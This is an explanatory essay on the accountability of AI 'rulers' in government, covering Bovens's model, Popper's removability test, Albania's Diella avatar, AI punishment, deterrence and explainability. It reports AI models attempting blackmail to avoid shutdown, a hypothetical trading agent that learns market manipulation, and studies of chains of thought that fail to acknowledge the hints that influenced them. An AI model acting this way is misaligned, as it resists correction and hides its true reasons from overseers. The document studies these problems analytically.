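# Accountability, answerability and removability of AI rulers

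## What accountability requires and where AI governs today

Accountability in government means that someone who holds public power must explain to someone else how they used it, and that the other party can question the explanation, judge the conduct and impose consequences. Ministers are accountable to parliaments, agencies to auditors, and governments to voters. These arrangements all developed around decisions that people made, but governments now also rely on artificial intelligence (AI). *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as helping governments to allocate resources and increasingly informing the decisions of courts and bureaucracies.

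An AI ruler is an AI system whose outputs settle public decisions, either because the law makes them binding or because officials routinely follow them. More broadly, government in which algorithms make or tightly constrain public decisions is called algocracy. The philosopher John Danaher's best-known worry about it is that citizens cannot see how such decisions are made. Opacity is one of several difficulties. A system might give excellent reasons but have nothing to lose, or give no reasons but be easy to switch off, so it helps to separate the parts of accountability before asking whether a machine can be accountable.

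### Actor, forum, consequences

The standard account of the parts of accountability comes from Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he objected that the word had become a general term of praise for well-behaved officials. He defined it more narrowly as a relation between an actor who owes an account and the forum the actor must answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an auditor or the voters.

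In an accountability relation, the actor first tells the forum what it did, what resulted and why it thought this was justified. The forum then asks questions. It may doubt that the information is complete, or accept the facts but doubt that the conduct was legitimate. Next it passes judgment, for example by approving the accounts or censuring an official. Finally, the actor may face consequences, which range from dismissal or a fine to bad publicity.

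The word "may" in that last stage means that consequences must be possible but need not follow. A minister who faces no consequences after an inquiry has still given an account, provided that the inquiry could have led to some. Where no consequence is possible, the actor is merely supplying information. Bovens also limited accountability to past conduct. Orders given in advance and an engineer's power to stop a program are forms of control, but neither requires anyone to explain anything.

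Answerability is the part of accountability that consists of giving reasons and responding to questions about them. A sanction is a consequence that a forum imposes on an actor for its conduct. Removability is whether people can end or replace a ruler in practice, not only in law. Bovens treats dismissal as one possible consequence, not as a separate stage, but removability differs enough from other consequences to need its own name.

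Even without AI, a person can be answerable for errors that others made. For example, a housing minister launches a grant scheme for home insulation. Installers claim for work they never did, the department inspects only one house in fifty, and half the budget is gone before anyone notices. Under the convention of ministerial responsibility, a minister answers to parliament for everything the department does. The housing minister therefore has to appear before a committee, even though the errors were made by officials and contractors the minister never met.

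A minister can be answerable without being sanctioned, as when the committee gets full and honest answers over two days and the governing party then votes down every motion of censure. A minister can also lose real power but keep the job, as when the prime minister hands the scheme to the treasury. If the prime minister instead drops the minister in a reshuffle the week before the hearing, and the successor truthfully tells the committee that they know nothing about the scheme, the minister has been removed without anyone explaining anything. A minister whom the prime minister could dismiss tomorrow is removable even if they serve ten years without trouble. The scheme may outlast three ministers if its contracts run for twenty years.

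In a similarly untidy recent case in Albania, a court and the government disagreed about who could suspend a minister. A special anti-corruption court suspended Belinda Balluku, the deputy prime minister and energy minister. Tirana Times' *Deputy Prime Minister Resuspended By Court Ruling* (2026) reports that the Constitutional Court left the suspension in force that February without ruling on the substance of the government's challenge. According to Alfapress' *The “Balluku” case and the constitutional doubts about a decision without precedent*, the special court held that the suspension needed no vote in parliament because Balluku kept her seat there. The government argued that suspending a minister requires a political procedure, not a judicial one.

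### Removal first, or reasons first

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper proposed that political theory ask how a society can arrange its institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. He thought that political theory since Plato had started from the wrong question, "Who should rule?" Answers such as "the wise" or "the people" make checks on the chosen rulers seem unnecessary. But no method of selection reliably finds wise rulers, and good rulers make mistakes. Popper thought it prudent to prepare for the worst leaders while trying to get the best.

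Popper therefore sorted governments by whether the governed can remove their rulers without bloodshed, for instance through a general election. He called governments that meet this test democracies, and those that the governed can remove only by a successful revolution tyrannies. The test also deals with an old puzzle, that a majority may vote for a tyrant. On Popper's account, the majority has no special claim to be right, and voting is valuable because it preserves people's ability to remove their rulers peacefully.

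An AI ruler is a new answer to "Who should rule?", the question Popper wanted to drop. The case for one usually rests on its competence or on its having no relatives to favor. As with philosopher-kings, even someone who believes these claims needs a way to remove the ruler in case they are false.

Other theorists think this asks too little of a government. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson argue in *Why Deliberative Democracy?* (2004) that people who make binding decisions owe reasons to those bound by them. Popper's test does little for a homeowner whom the insulation scheme wrongly refuses, because an election comes every four years or so, bundles thousands of decisions into one vote, and may never go the way of a permanent minority. A specific reason is more useful. The homeowner can correct a factual mistake in it or seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public decision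 was lawful, not whether it was the best one.

A follower of Popper can answer that a ruler whom nobody can dismiss gives explanations only as a courtesy and may stop. The other side can reply that voters who hear no reasons cannot tell a bad ruler from an unlucky one. Both seem right, and with human rulers a society seldom has to choose between removability and explanation, because the minister who gives the reasons also fears dismissal. With a machine, the two can be completely separate, since a language model will generate a fluent justification on request, at no risk to itself, whether or not anyone can turn it off. If a society could secure only one, Popper's preference for removability looks safer, because removal still limits the damage when the reasons turn out to be false, though it does much less for the homeowner.

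### Four degrees of AI rule

How much accountability is at stake depends on how much the AI system decides. In the mildest case, the system only advises, as when a model forecasts how many households will apply for insulation grants and the minister weighs the forecast along with many other factors.

At the second degree, the system makes a recommendation that officials usually follow. It scores each application, and a caseworker sees the score and signs a decision that nearly always matches it. The third degree is the automated decision, in which a computer system makes an official decision with no human judgment, or only nominal human judgment, on the individual case. The software approves or refuses the application, and that determines whether the money is paid.

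The fourth degree is general authority over policy. A system with that authority would choose whether to insulate homes at all, how much tax to raise for it, and what to give up when two goals conflict. People have put AI systems forward as election candidates, but no country has given one this authority.

An AI system starts to be a ruler when its advice becomes a recommendation that officials usually follow, but that boundary is the hardest to locate. Statutes are little help, because in law the caseworker decides either way. The caseworker may even hold a human override, meaning the legal and practical power to reject or reverse the machine's decision. But that power may be hard to use in practice if the caseworker has forty files a day and a manager who queries every departure from the score. A high rate of agreement with the scores is weak evidence that officials defer too much, since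 the scores may be good. The concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should have led to a different decision. To detect it, someone has to examine what officials did in cases where the file contradicted the score.

From the second degree upwards, a wrong decision can also create a responsibility gap, where no one meets the usual conditions for being responsible for the harm. The caseworker trusted the score in good faith, the supplier delivered what the contract specified, and the minister never saw the file. One proposed remedy is a liable signatory, a named person who approves the machine's decisions and bears legal consequences for them. Other proposals limit the system's powers. A sunset clause makes a power lapse on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A mandate sets out in advance the goals, powers and limits of a body or system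 to which the legislature delegates authority, as central bank mandates do in many countries.

### Diella, the Albanian "minister"

In September 2025 Albania appeared to move most of the way up this scale. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new cabinet that included Diella ("sun"), an AI avatar in traditional dress, and promised public tenders that would be "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) describes its appearance in parliament on 18 September, when the chamber's screens played a message that included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional." Opposition deputies walked out. The message was not an account in Bovens's sense, because deputies could not question a video.

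The president's list of ministers, however, did not include Diella. Instead, a clause gave Rama, in DW's translation, "responsibility for the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW places this clause, as Article 2, in the decree of 15 September that appointed the cabinet. The Constitutional Court's own text, printed in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), places Article 2 in decree no. 331 of 12 September, which appointed Rama as prime minister, and mentions a further sentence in decree no. 333 of 15 September. This small correction fits the content of the clause, which gives Rama a duty and appoints nobody else.

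Critics objected that a minister must be a human being. The lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that the constitutional meaning of "minister" is inseparable from a physical person who answers to citizens. DW cites Article 100 of the constitution for this rule, but that article covers how the Council of Ministers makes decisions. Article 103 is more relevant. Under it, anyone eligible to be a deputy may become a minister, and only citizens are eligible to be deputies. The objection therefore holds by inference, although the constitution does not explicitly ban non-human ministers.

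Thirty-nine deputies of the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses, arguing that the president had created a new ministerial structure and given Rama a responsibility with no basis in the constitution or statute. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, and the decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported.

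The court did not approve an AI minister, though that headline could suggest it did. It considered three possible grounds for reviewing the clauses and found that none applied. The clauses were not general rules, because they had legal effect only on the prime minister. The deputies had no standing to bring a dispute over powers between branches of the state, because they were not a party to one. The rules on who may hold constitutional office did not apply, because the court found no office-holder, whatever the decrees called Diella. The court added that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers, and that AI cannot change the constitutional order of responsibility and accountability.

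The court's full reasoning followed on 9 November. In the passages that appear in Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the court calls the virtual minister a program with no legal capacity or rights of its own. The court also says it is not a ministry, because it has no organisation, assets or legal responsibility. The judges treated it as an instrument for processing data in public procurement. Two of them, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck down the clauses as unconstitutional.

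The result is mostly good for accountability. Rama cannot pass responsibility to the avatar, and parliament can question him or bring down the government. But a human minister also faces individual checks. A court could suspend Balluku and leave the rest of the cabinet in place, while deputies who object only to Diella have to persuade Rama, pass a law or bring down the whole government. The court's reasoning also rests on the factual premise that Diella is a tool. That premise would become false if the officials who award contracts came to follow its output routinely, even though the legal description would stay the same.

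Little in the public record suggests that this has happened. In October 2025 the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj told DW that Diella was "just a chatbot", and the government had released nothing about its training data, its code or the people supervising it. In February 2026, *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) still found no public evidence of autonomous decisions. The best description of what Diella does, which is the work of a service counter, comes from a video message of 17 November 2026, transcribed in JavaNews' *Më pak burokraci* (2026). By the government's own figures, Diella had handled more than 3 million interactions on e-Albania, the state's online services portal, since January 2025, and had helped to issue over 160,000 sealed documents. In version 4.0, then 17 days old, a citizen makes a request in ordinary language, and the assistant opens the right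 service and helps to prepare the document.

The people around the system have had to answer to courts. Shehu reports that in December 2025 the special anti-corruption court ordered measures including house arrest against senior officials of AKSHI, the agency that oversees Diella, in an investigation of alleged irregularities in tenders. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice the avatar uses, is suing for €1 million, alleging that they were used without consent. The defendants are the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, a private company and Rama, but not Diella, which cannot be sued because it has no legal capacity.

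Diella has yet to take on most of the procurement work for which Rama first announced it. On 17 November 2026, Rama presented a new model of centralised purchasing and said that a second assistant, "Gjoni", would soon join Diella in handling procurement, and that both would gain much more control over the process. Gazeta Shqip's *“Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni”, kryeministri Rama zbulon rolin* reports that losing bidders would be able to check the record by hand, page by page, and that humans would still make the decisions. On that description, the two assistants would give either advice or recommendations that officials usually follow. Rama's remarks don't settle which, and it will depend on how often the officials awarding the contracts go against what the assistants suggest.

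## Whether an AI system can be blamed or punished

If Diella or Gjoni steered a contract to the wrong firm, prosecutors could investigate the officials who signed it, and parliament could question Rama. It is less clear what anyone could do to the software. To blame an actor is to judge that it did wrong and was at fault, and to punish it is to impose a burden on it for that reason. Sanctions include more than punishment, because a forum can also take powers away from an agency that made an honest mistake. An AI ruler could therefore be sanctioned even if it could not be blamed.

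### Control, knowledge and moral reasons

Philosophers and criminal lawyers usually set three conditions for blame. The actor must have controlled what it did, must have known or been able to know what it was doing, and must be able to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A caseworker who approves a false claim at gunpoint lacks control, and one deceived by a clever forger lacks knowledge. A toddler who shoves another child on purpose may have both, but cannot yet weigh the reasons against shoving.

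Present-day AI systems have control in a limited sense. Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), treats a machine's autonomy as a matter of degree. A landmine can do one thing without an operator, and a self-driving car can do many. An AI agent running the home-insulation scheme could decide which documents to request and which installers to check without an official choosing those steps. But as Nerantzi and Sartor point out in *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), an agent can be autonomous in this sense without being able to choose or reassess its goals. Caseworkers do not choose their upbringing either, but a manager cannot rewrite their aims between one file and the next, as an operator could with an AI agent.

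Knowledge varies with the system. A model that turns fifty fields on a form into a score holds no information about what a winter without insulation is like. A language model can describe that winter accurately, but whether this counts as knowing is disputed. Intention may be easier to establish. Nerantzi and Sartor imagine an AI trading agent, told only to maximise profit, that learns to mislead other traders by placing large orders and cancelling them before they go through. They argue that the agent intends the manipulation because it selects manipulation as a means to its goal, and that it need not be conscious to have this intention.

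They think such an agent does not respond to moral reasons. It takes the prospect of a fine into account, but not the wrongness of deceiving people. A research project on AI crime at the Max Planck Institute takes the same view and places AI agents between persons and things. On this view, AI agents may commit crimes intentionally but, like children, are not culpable, so only the humans behind them are candidates for punishment.

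This describes a profit-maximising trader better than it describes a language model. Developers train language models on ethical guidelines, and a model will often change its answer when a user raises a moral objection. But it may also do so when the user merely rephrases the question, and an official who did that would not seem to be weighing reasons.

The argument that a machine could be blamed draws on functionalism, the view that a state is an intention because of its role in guiding behaviour, whatever the system is made of. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) discusses two legal scholars who argue along these lines. Gabriel Hallevy holds that a machine that meets every element of an offence can be liable for it, as a corporation can. Ying Hu requires that the machine make non-trivial moral decisions, be able to communicate them to people, and act without immediate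 supervision.

An agent built on a current language model arguably meets all of Hu's conditions already, which makes them look too weak. They show that a machine makes moral decisions, but not that it could have recognised why a decision was wrong and acted accordingly. Suppose a future system responded to the moral features of a case however people described them, kept to its judgment under pressure from its operator, and revised its aims after recognising a mistake. A functionalist would then have little reason to withhold blame, though someone who thinks blame requires a capacity for guilt or suffering would still object. Nobody has shown that a system in public use has these abilities, so a legislature should not rely on being able to blame one.

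### Retribution without a culprit

Punishment has several purposes, and not all of them depend on blame. Retribution gives wrongdoers what they deserve, deterrence discourages future wrongs by threatening a penalty, and correction changes or removes whatever caused the harm.

Retribution is the hardest aim of punishment to achieve when an AI system causes harm. Danaher argues that people who suffer harm look for a culprit, and that robots will cause a growing share of harm. Robots lack the moral capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and their makers often could not have foreseen what they would do. People will therefore want to punish someone when no one is a fitting target, which Danaher calls the retribution gap. Compensation is easier, because the law can make someone pay without proof of fault or set up an insurance fund. A fund can pay a homeowner whom the insulation scheme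 wrongly refused, but there may still be no one who deserves punishment for the refusal.

People seem to want to punish machines. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2020) gave 3,315 US residents a short account of a harm in medicine or war caused by an AI program, a robot or a person. Participants rated the machines as barely aware of what they had done, but their wish to punish them averaged 1.42 on a scale from 0 to 3, compared with 2.41 for the person. On average, they doubted that punishment would deter a machine or achieve retribution, and they opposed letting machines own assets that a court could take.

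Participants thought that machines could learn from their wrongdoing, and the researchers suggest that people who want to punish machines may really want to reform them. Their data weigh against this, because the wish to punish had almost no correlation with belief in reform (−0.02), compared with 0.34 for belief in deterrence and 0.28 for retribution. The scenarios were set in hospitals and on battlefields, however, and a refused grant may provoke less anger.

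When people have no fitting target for their anger, they may direct it at an unfitting one. *Operational Agency* (2026) recounts that after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver instead. Near Phoenix, people threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires, apparently in retaliation. Some philosophers reply that people can learn to restrain such feelings, or that the lack of a fitting target matters only if it destabilises institutions.

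Punishing an AI system to satisfy its victims is an unattractive option. Abbott and Sarch compare it to giving in to a mob, and worry that it would present AI as an actor on a par with a human being. In government, a minister could also announce the deletion of a discredited system and hope that the inquiry ends there.

### When a penalty deters

Deterrence needs an actor that compares the results of its options, whether or not the actor is blameworthy. In the simplest version of the economic theory of crime, a penalty deters when

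p × S > G

where p is the probability of detection, S is the size of the penalty, and G is how much more the wrongdoing pays than lawful conduct.

Nerantzi and Sartor give figures for their trading agent. Lawful trading earns it 2 and manipulation earns it 10. Manipulation has a 20% chance of being detected, which would bring a reputational loss of 2, so it is worth 9.6 on average and the agent chooses it. A fine of 100 lowers that average to −10.4, and the agent trades lawfully. G, the average advantage of manipulation over lawful trading before any fine, is 7.6, so any fine above 38 would deter the agent. If regulators caught only 5% of manipulations, the fine would have to exceed 158, and a fine of 100 would no longer deter the agent.

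The fine works in this example only because the agent's objective is its user's money. A fuller condition includes a weight, w, for how much the penalty counts in the system's objective:

w × p × S > G

Suppose a housing department scores grant applications with a model that its supplier trained to reproduce caseworkers' past decisions. Nothing in the model's objective corresponds to a fine, so the weight w given to a fine is zero, and no fine on the model is large enough to change its scores.

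The department could add a term for penalties to the system's objective, or it could forbid the unlawful conduct directly. Nerantzi and Sartor accept that designers can build a system that treats the law as a command, but they prefer one that treats legal penalties as prices, partly because private law sometimes tolerates a breach if the party pays compensation. That preference seems wrong for a public authority, which should not break the law whenever the benefit exceeds the fine.

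Agents built on language models can read about a penalty and adjust to it without retraining. In 2019 Abbott and Sarch thought that the AI systems then in use would probably not respond to punishment, though destroying a system might deter its developers and owners, who would lose the income from it. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, argue that AI agents can respond, because they already work around costs and obstacles in pursuit of a task. The same researchers have also built a simulation in which language models react to changing legal incentives. Reacting to incentives in a simulation is weaker evidence than being deterred in real use, but it would be rash to assume that AI systems never respond to penalties.

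The penalty also has to reach the right target. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either misbehaves. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter her. With AI, it can be hard even to tell how many separate agents there are. Copies of one model might score grants in one ministry and audit taxes in another, and if the copies share a goal, shutting down the grant scorer may do little to hinder that goal.

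An actor that wants to avoid a penalty can obey, but it can also hide the offence or obstruct enforcement. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid shutdown. An AI ruler that maintained the records auditors rely on would have some control over its chance of being caught. Human politicians face a similar temptation, since wanting to stay in office gives them a reason both to behave well and to hide misconduct.

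### Correction without blame

A government can deal with a faulty AI system without blaming it, much as carmakers recall vehicles with bad brakes. It can retrain the system, changing the parameters that produce its decisions so that it handles similar cases differently in future. It can restrict what the system may do, for example by letting it approve grants while a caseworker decides every refusal. It can also delete the system. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) lists taking a demonstrably faulty AI out of operation as one purpose of sanctions, and sanctions can serve this purpose even if the system does not deserve or fear punishment.

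Machines are easier to correct than officials in one respect, because a single update can reach every copy of a model, whereas a department has to retrain its caseworkers and may not succeed. But the model may not generalise the correction as intended. Arbel and colleagues compare training to scolding a puppy, which may learn not to wet the living room but still wet the bedroom. A scorer that has stopped penalising applicants for their age might still penalise them for details correlated with age, such as how long they have owned their home. Deleting the scorer is no more reliable a fix if the department then buys a replacement trained on the same data.

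Correcting an AI system can also make its past errors harder to explain. Abbott and Sarch observe that explaining a system's output may require its earlier versions and the data it used. If the department overwrites the faulty version before the committee meets, future applicants may be safer, but the committee will find it harder to establish what went wrong for past ones. A forum should therefore secure a copy before it orders any changes. It must also have the wrong decisions reversed, because retraining the model does not insulate the houses of people who were wrongly refused.

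### Legal persons with something to lose

AI systems normally lack legal capacity, as Diella does. Legislatures could change this, because a legal person is any entity to which the law gives rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, and so is a river in New Zealand. On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution was not binding and concerned compensation, not guilt. AI and robotics experts criticized the idea in an open letter. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed laws that rule out legal personhood for AI.

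Abbott and Sarch examine the more radical step of making AI criminally liable when a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it, and no identifiable person is culpable. One method is to attribute a developer's or owner's state of mind to the machine, as the law attributes employees' states of mind to a corporation. They recognise that this helps least when no person is culpable, because there is then no guilty mind to attribute. If a developer did have a guilty mind, prosecutors could charge the developer. Another method is to create offences for AI that require no guilty mind. Such offences are often unjust to people, but Abbott and Sarch think they would not be unjust to machines that have no interests of their own.

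They go on to reject this case because punishing AI would require radical changes to the law, might hurt innocent owners and users, and could encourage claims that AI has rights. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, together with wider civil liability. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) also describes personhood for AI agents as impractical, and questions what punishment could mean for something without a body. Swiss police faced a mild version of this problem in 2015, when they took into custody Random Darknet Shopper, a program that had bought Ecstasy online as part of an art project. They eventually returned the program, but not the Ecstasy, to its creators.

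Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a different objection in 2017. As Lima and colleagues summarise it, electronic personhood could shield humans from liability they deserve. A company might place a risky system inside an electronic person with almost no money. Victims would sue and win but collect almost nothing, and the company would keep the profits.

Later proposals try to give the artificial person money to pay claims. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* adapts the *peculium*, a fund that Roman masters let slaves manage, into registered capital or insurance for AI agents. Victims could then collect something, but a Roman owner was liable only up to the value of the fund, and a modern version with the same cap would still shield owners from larger claims. Arbel and colleagues propose an "A-corp", a company that AI agents run and identifiable humans own. This answers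 the objection more directly, because the owners could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented.

Ordinary corporations have no minds or bodies either, but the law still punishes them. A fine takes assets that shareholders care about, and prosecutors can charge individual officers. But *Operational Agency* argues that corporate criminal liability presupposes a culpable human whose intent the law can attribute to the company.

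An AI ruler fits this model badly. The ministers and officials who deploy it are the closest thing it has to officers, and they are accountable in their own right. Its assets would be public money, so if a court fined the system that scores insulation grants, the payment would probably come out of the housing budget and leave homeowners worse off. An A-corp would not solve this, because the state would presumably own any A-corp that governed. Parliament could still take away the system's authority, for instance by returning all refusals to caseworkers.

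## Whether an AI system can explain and justify its decisions

Once caseworkers handle refusals again, a homeowner can ask one of them why the department said no. Whether a machine could answer depends on whether the homeowner wants an explanation, a justification or a commitment. An explanation gives the cause of the decision, for example that the score fell because the house dates from 1995. A justification shows why the decision was right, perhaps because newer houses lose less heat and the money does more good elsewhere. A commitment is a promise to apply that reason in the next case, so the department will pay if the homeowner proves that the house dates from 1962, or if a neighbour applies with a house of that age.

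Human officials can explain a decision accurately without justifying it, as when a caseworker admits to refusing a grant application out of dislike. If the applicant's house also happens to be too new to qualify, that would justify the refusal, but it played no part in the decision. Even where the law requires officials to give reasons, a sound reason is of little use to a neighbour who applies the following week if the department has already abandoned it.

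### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) argues that government by algorithm can lose its legitimacy, the property that gives a coercive procedure rightful authority over people's lives. Danaher separates two complaints about such systems. One is that they collect personal data covertly, which is a matter of privacy. The other is that nobody affected can follow their reasoning, and his argument concerns only this opacity:

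1. A public decision-making procedure is legitimate only if people can participate in it and understand it.
2. The more a government relies on algorithmic systems, the less people can participate in its decisions and understand them.
3. Reliance on algorithmic systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher modelled this on the philosopher David Estlund's discussion of epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund grants that some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and that some people are better at recognising those outcomes. If putting these people in charge makes good outcomes more likely, and good outcomes make a government legitimate, then apparently they should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he thinks a government must be able to justify its procedures to people in terms they can understand and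 accept, and superior knowledge does not guarantee that.

Danaher takes from Estlund both the reason rule by experts is attractive and the objection to it. Governments hand decisions to algorithms because the results seem better, which is also why they might hand them to experts, and the requirement of an accessible justification counts against both. He drops Estlund's assumption that the wise form a stable class of generally superior people. A program might be better than people at choosing whom to audit for tax and useless at everything else, and a government that deferred to it would still be favouring it for its knowledge. Estlund's premises explain why algocracy is attractive, but Danaher's conclusion does not depend on them. His objection would stand even if the program were proven excellent at choosing audits, though proof that it was bad at this would be a further objection.

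Danaher's main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. Software assigns each new item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side and workers need the software to find anything. They understand that the purpose is to save space and time, but no human could keep track of the stock. Danaher thinks this level of understanding is too low for government. Taxpayers who know only that a program flags likely evaders cannot challenge the factors it uses. They need to understand more than the program's general aim, though not every calculation.

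Governments could try to use only systems that people can understand. Danaher sees three obstacles: suppliers and agencies keep systems secret, machine learning produces rules that even programmers struggle to interpret, and many programs interact with one another. *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* argues that the problem may be overestimated, because many systems use simpler models such as decision trees, and there are promising ways to explain individual outputs of the complex ones. The housing department could probably run its scheme on a one-page table of points. A government that installs an opaque system when a simple one would do is choosing to make itself harder to understand.

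Danaher also worries that if only specialists can understand a system, citizens and courts would have to trust them, and algocracy would turn into epistocracy. This objection seems to demand too much. Few citizens can check the arithmetic behind a state pension, but an opposition party can hire its own actuary and put the actuary's questions to the minister. That is enough for accountability, which needs a forum able to test the reasons, but not for the general participation Danaher wants.

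### Results in place of reasons

In *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, Sætra (2020) imagines a society that discovers a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and constraints, and it returns policies. It has clearly outperformed human experts in rigorous tests and made no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks that a society with such a box should consider using it, and that an AI system might one day resemble it closely enough to govern.

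The argument has three premises. Politics should first settle a society's fundamental values. Governments should then carry out the policies that best serve those values. AI is better than people at finding such policies in certain scientific, technical and economic areas. Sætra assumed the last premise for the sake of argument and did not believe it was true of the AI of 2020.

Sætra argues that results can take the place of reasons. Politicians already adopt tax reforms without understanding the economics, because advisers tell them what the reforms should achieve. Sætra also argues that requiring people to understand an AI system's reasoning would make the system pointless, since its value lies in reasoning that people cannot do themselves, and that opacity can make a system harder to cheat. Finally, Sætra claims that a decision is transparent by definition if nobody hides the method or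 the inputs. This last argument is weak, because a department could publish every parameter of its scoring model and a homeowner it refused would learn nothing from them.

The defence holds only if humans set the goals, preferably through a democratic process. A human oversight council must also set the system's direction and check that it does what people want. Sætra suggests that either this council or the system's producers could be accountable for the outcome. There must also be a backup, so that people can intervene or reduce the system's role. This is needed because models can stop working well when behaviour changes, as those trained on normal behaviour did during the Covid-19 pandemic.

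Good results can most easily replace reasons when a policy affects everyone in similar ways and its effects soon show. With traffic lights, Sætra's own example, hardly any driver will ask why a particular light stayed red if journeys get faster and fewer people die. Results are a weaker substitute for reasons in decisions about grants. Suppose caseworkers wrongly refuse 80 applicants in every 1,000 and the box wrongly refuses 30. That record is a good justification for using the box, but it does not justify any of the 30 refusals, and those applicants cannot use it to find a factual error to correct.

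Goals are also hard to separate from means. A box given the goal of reducing fuel poverty has to choose between insulating many city flats cheaply and a few farmhouses at great expense. Sætra accepts that technical questions are political too, which suggests that the council would have to keep returning to such choices. If it saw that farmhouses were being left cold, it could change the goal or suspend the box, but it could not find out the reasoning behind that result. Even the results may be hard to judge when the system is more capable than the people judging it.

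Sætra claims only that an AI technocracy might improve on present arrangements, in which experts already make decisions that politicians do not understand. But a committee can ask an expert, such as an economist, what evidence would change her forecast, and then put her answer to a rival. Sætra's council would be a real forum with its own powers, but the people it questioned could explain only how they built and tested the system. The council would therefore provide more control than answerability.

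### Whether an algorithm owes anyone reasons

Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, attacks Danaher's requirement of understanding more directly. Volkov accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads to breaches of the public's rights and of duties owed to the public. A minister who conceals the grounds for a decision, for example, wrongs people who were entitled to hear them. Algorithmic decision-makers, however, seem not to be bound by such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards people apply to human rulers would apply less strongly to them. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy need another basis for their objection, not that algocracy is legitimate.

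The first part of this argument is persuasive. It explains why many people are bothered by opaque software when it refuses someone benefits, but almost nobody is when it controls a traffic light. It is also plausible that present AI systems owe no duties, since it is doubtful that they respond to moral reasons at all.

But the people who install the system still have duties. If a town council puts a guard dog in a public park and it bites a child, the council cannot excuse itself by saying that dogs have no obligations. Lazar (2024), in *Lecture I*, holds that relations between people and bots have so far been reducible to relations between people, because somebody designs or deploys the bot. *What we owe to decision-subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they decide about, and that using automated systems sometimes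 violates these duties. If so, a housing department that cannot find out why its scorer refuses people may be failing in its own duty to consider their cases properly, even if the scorer has no duties.

Volkov's argument becomes stronger as the people who chose the system leave office or die. Suppose voters install an AI ruler by referendum, and fifty years later no living official chose it or can explain how it works. Lazar allows that generative AI may eventually upset the simple reduction to human relations, and this could be such a case. Even then, officials who could replace the ruler but decided to keep it would owe the public a reason. If nobody could replace it, that would be a more serious complaint than its opacity.

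### Whether stated reasoning matches what drove the answer

Danaher wrote before officials could ask a language model to explain itself in plain English. Many current models also write out their reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it accurately reflects what produced the answer. If chains of thought were reliably faithful, they would undermine Danaher's claim that relying on algorithms makes decisions harder to understand.

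In one common test, researchers put a multiple-choice question to a model, then repeat it with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that a professor prefers it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought acknowledges this. Anthropic ran a test of this kind in 2025 with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When training had led a model to exploit hints for reward, it acknowledged them less than 2% of the time.

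Young repeated the test on 12 models with publicly downloadable parameters, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of this variation.

These percentages depend heavily on the wording of the hints and the scoring method. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its 2025 figure, and Young suspects that more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment contributed. For hints about a professor's opinion, the rate was 53.9% when an AI judge decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint, but 97.3% under a method that also accepted a keyword match. The reasoning seems to have often mentioned the professor without presenting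 the professor's view as the basis for the answer.

The gap between the reasoning and the final answer matters more for government. Using a rough keyword count, Young found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgment, though short answers may leave out most of the reasoning anyway. Either way, a homeowner who sees only the final answer could miss an influence that an auditor would find in the full record.

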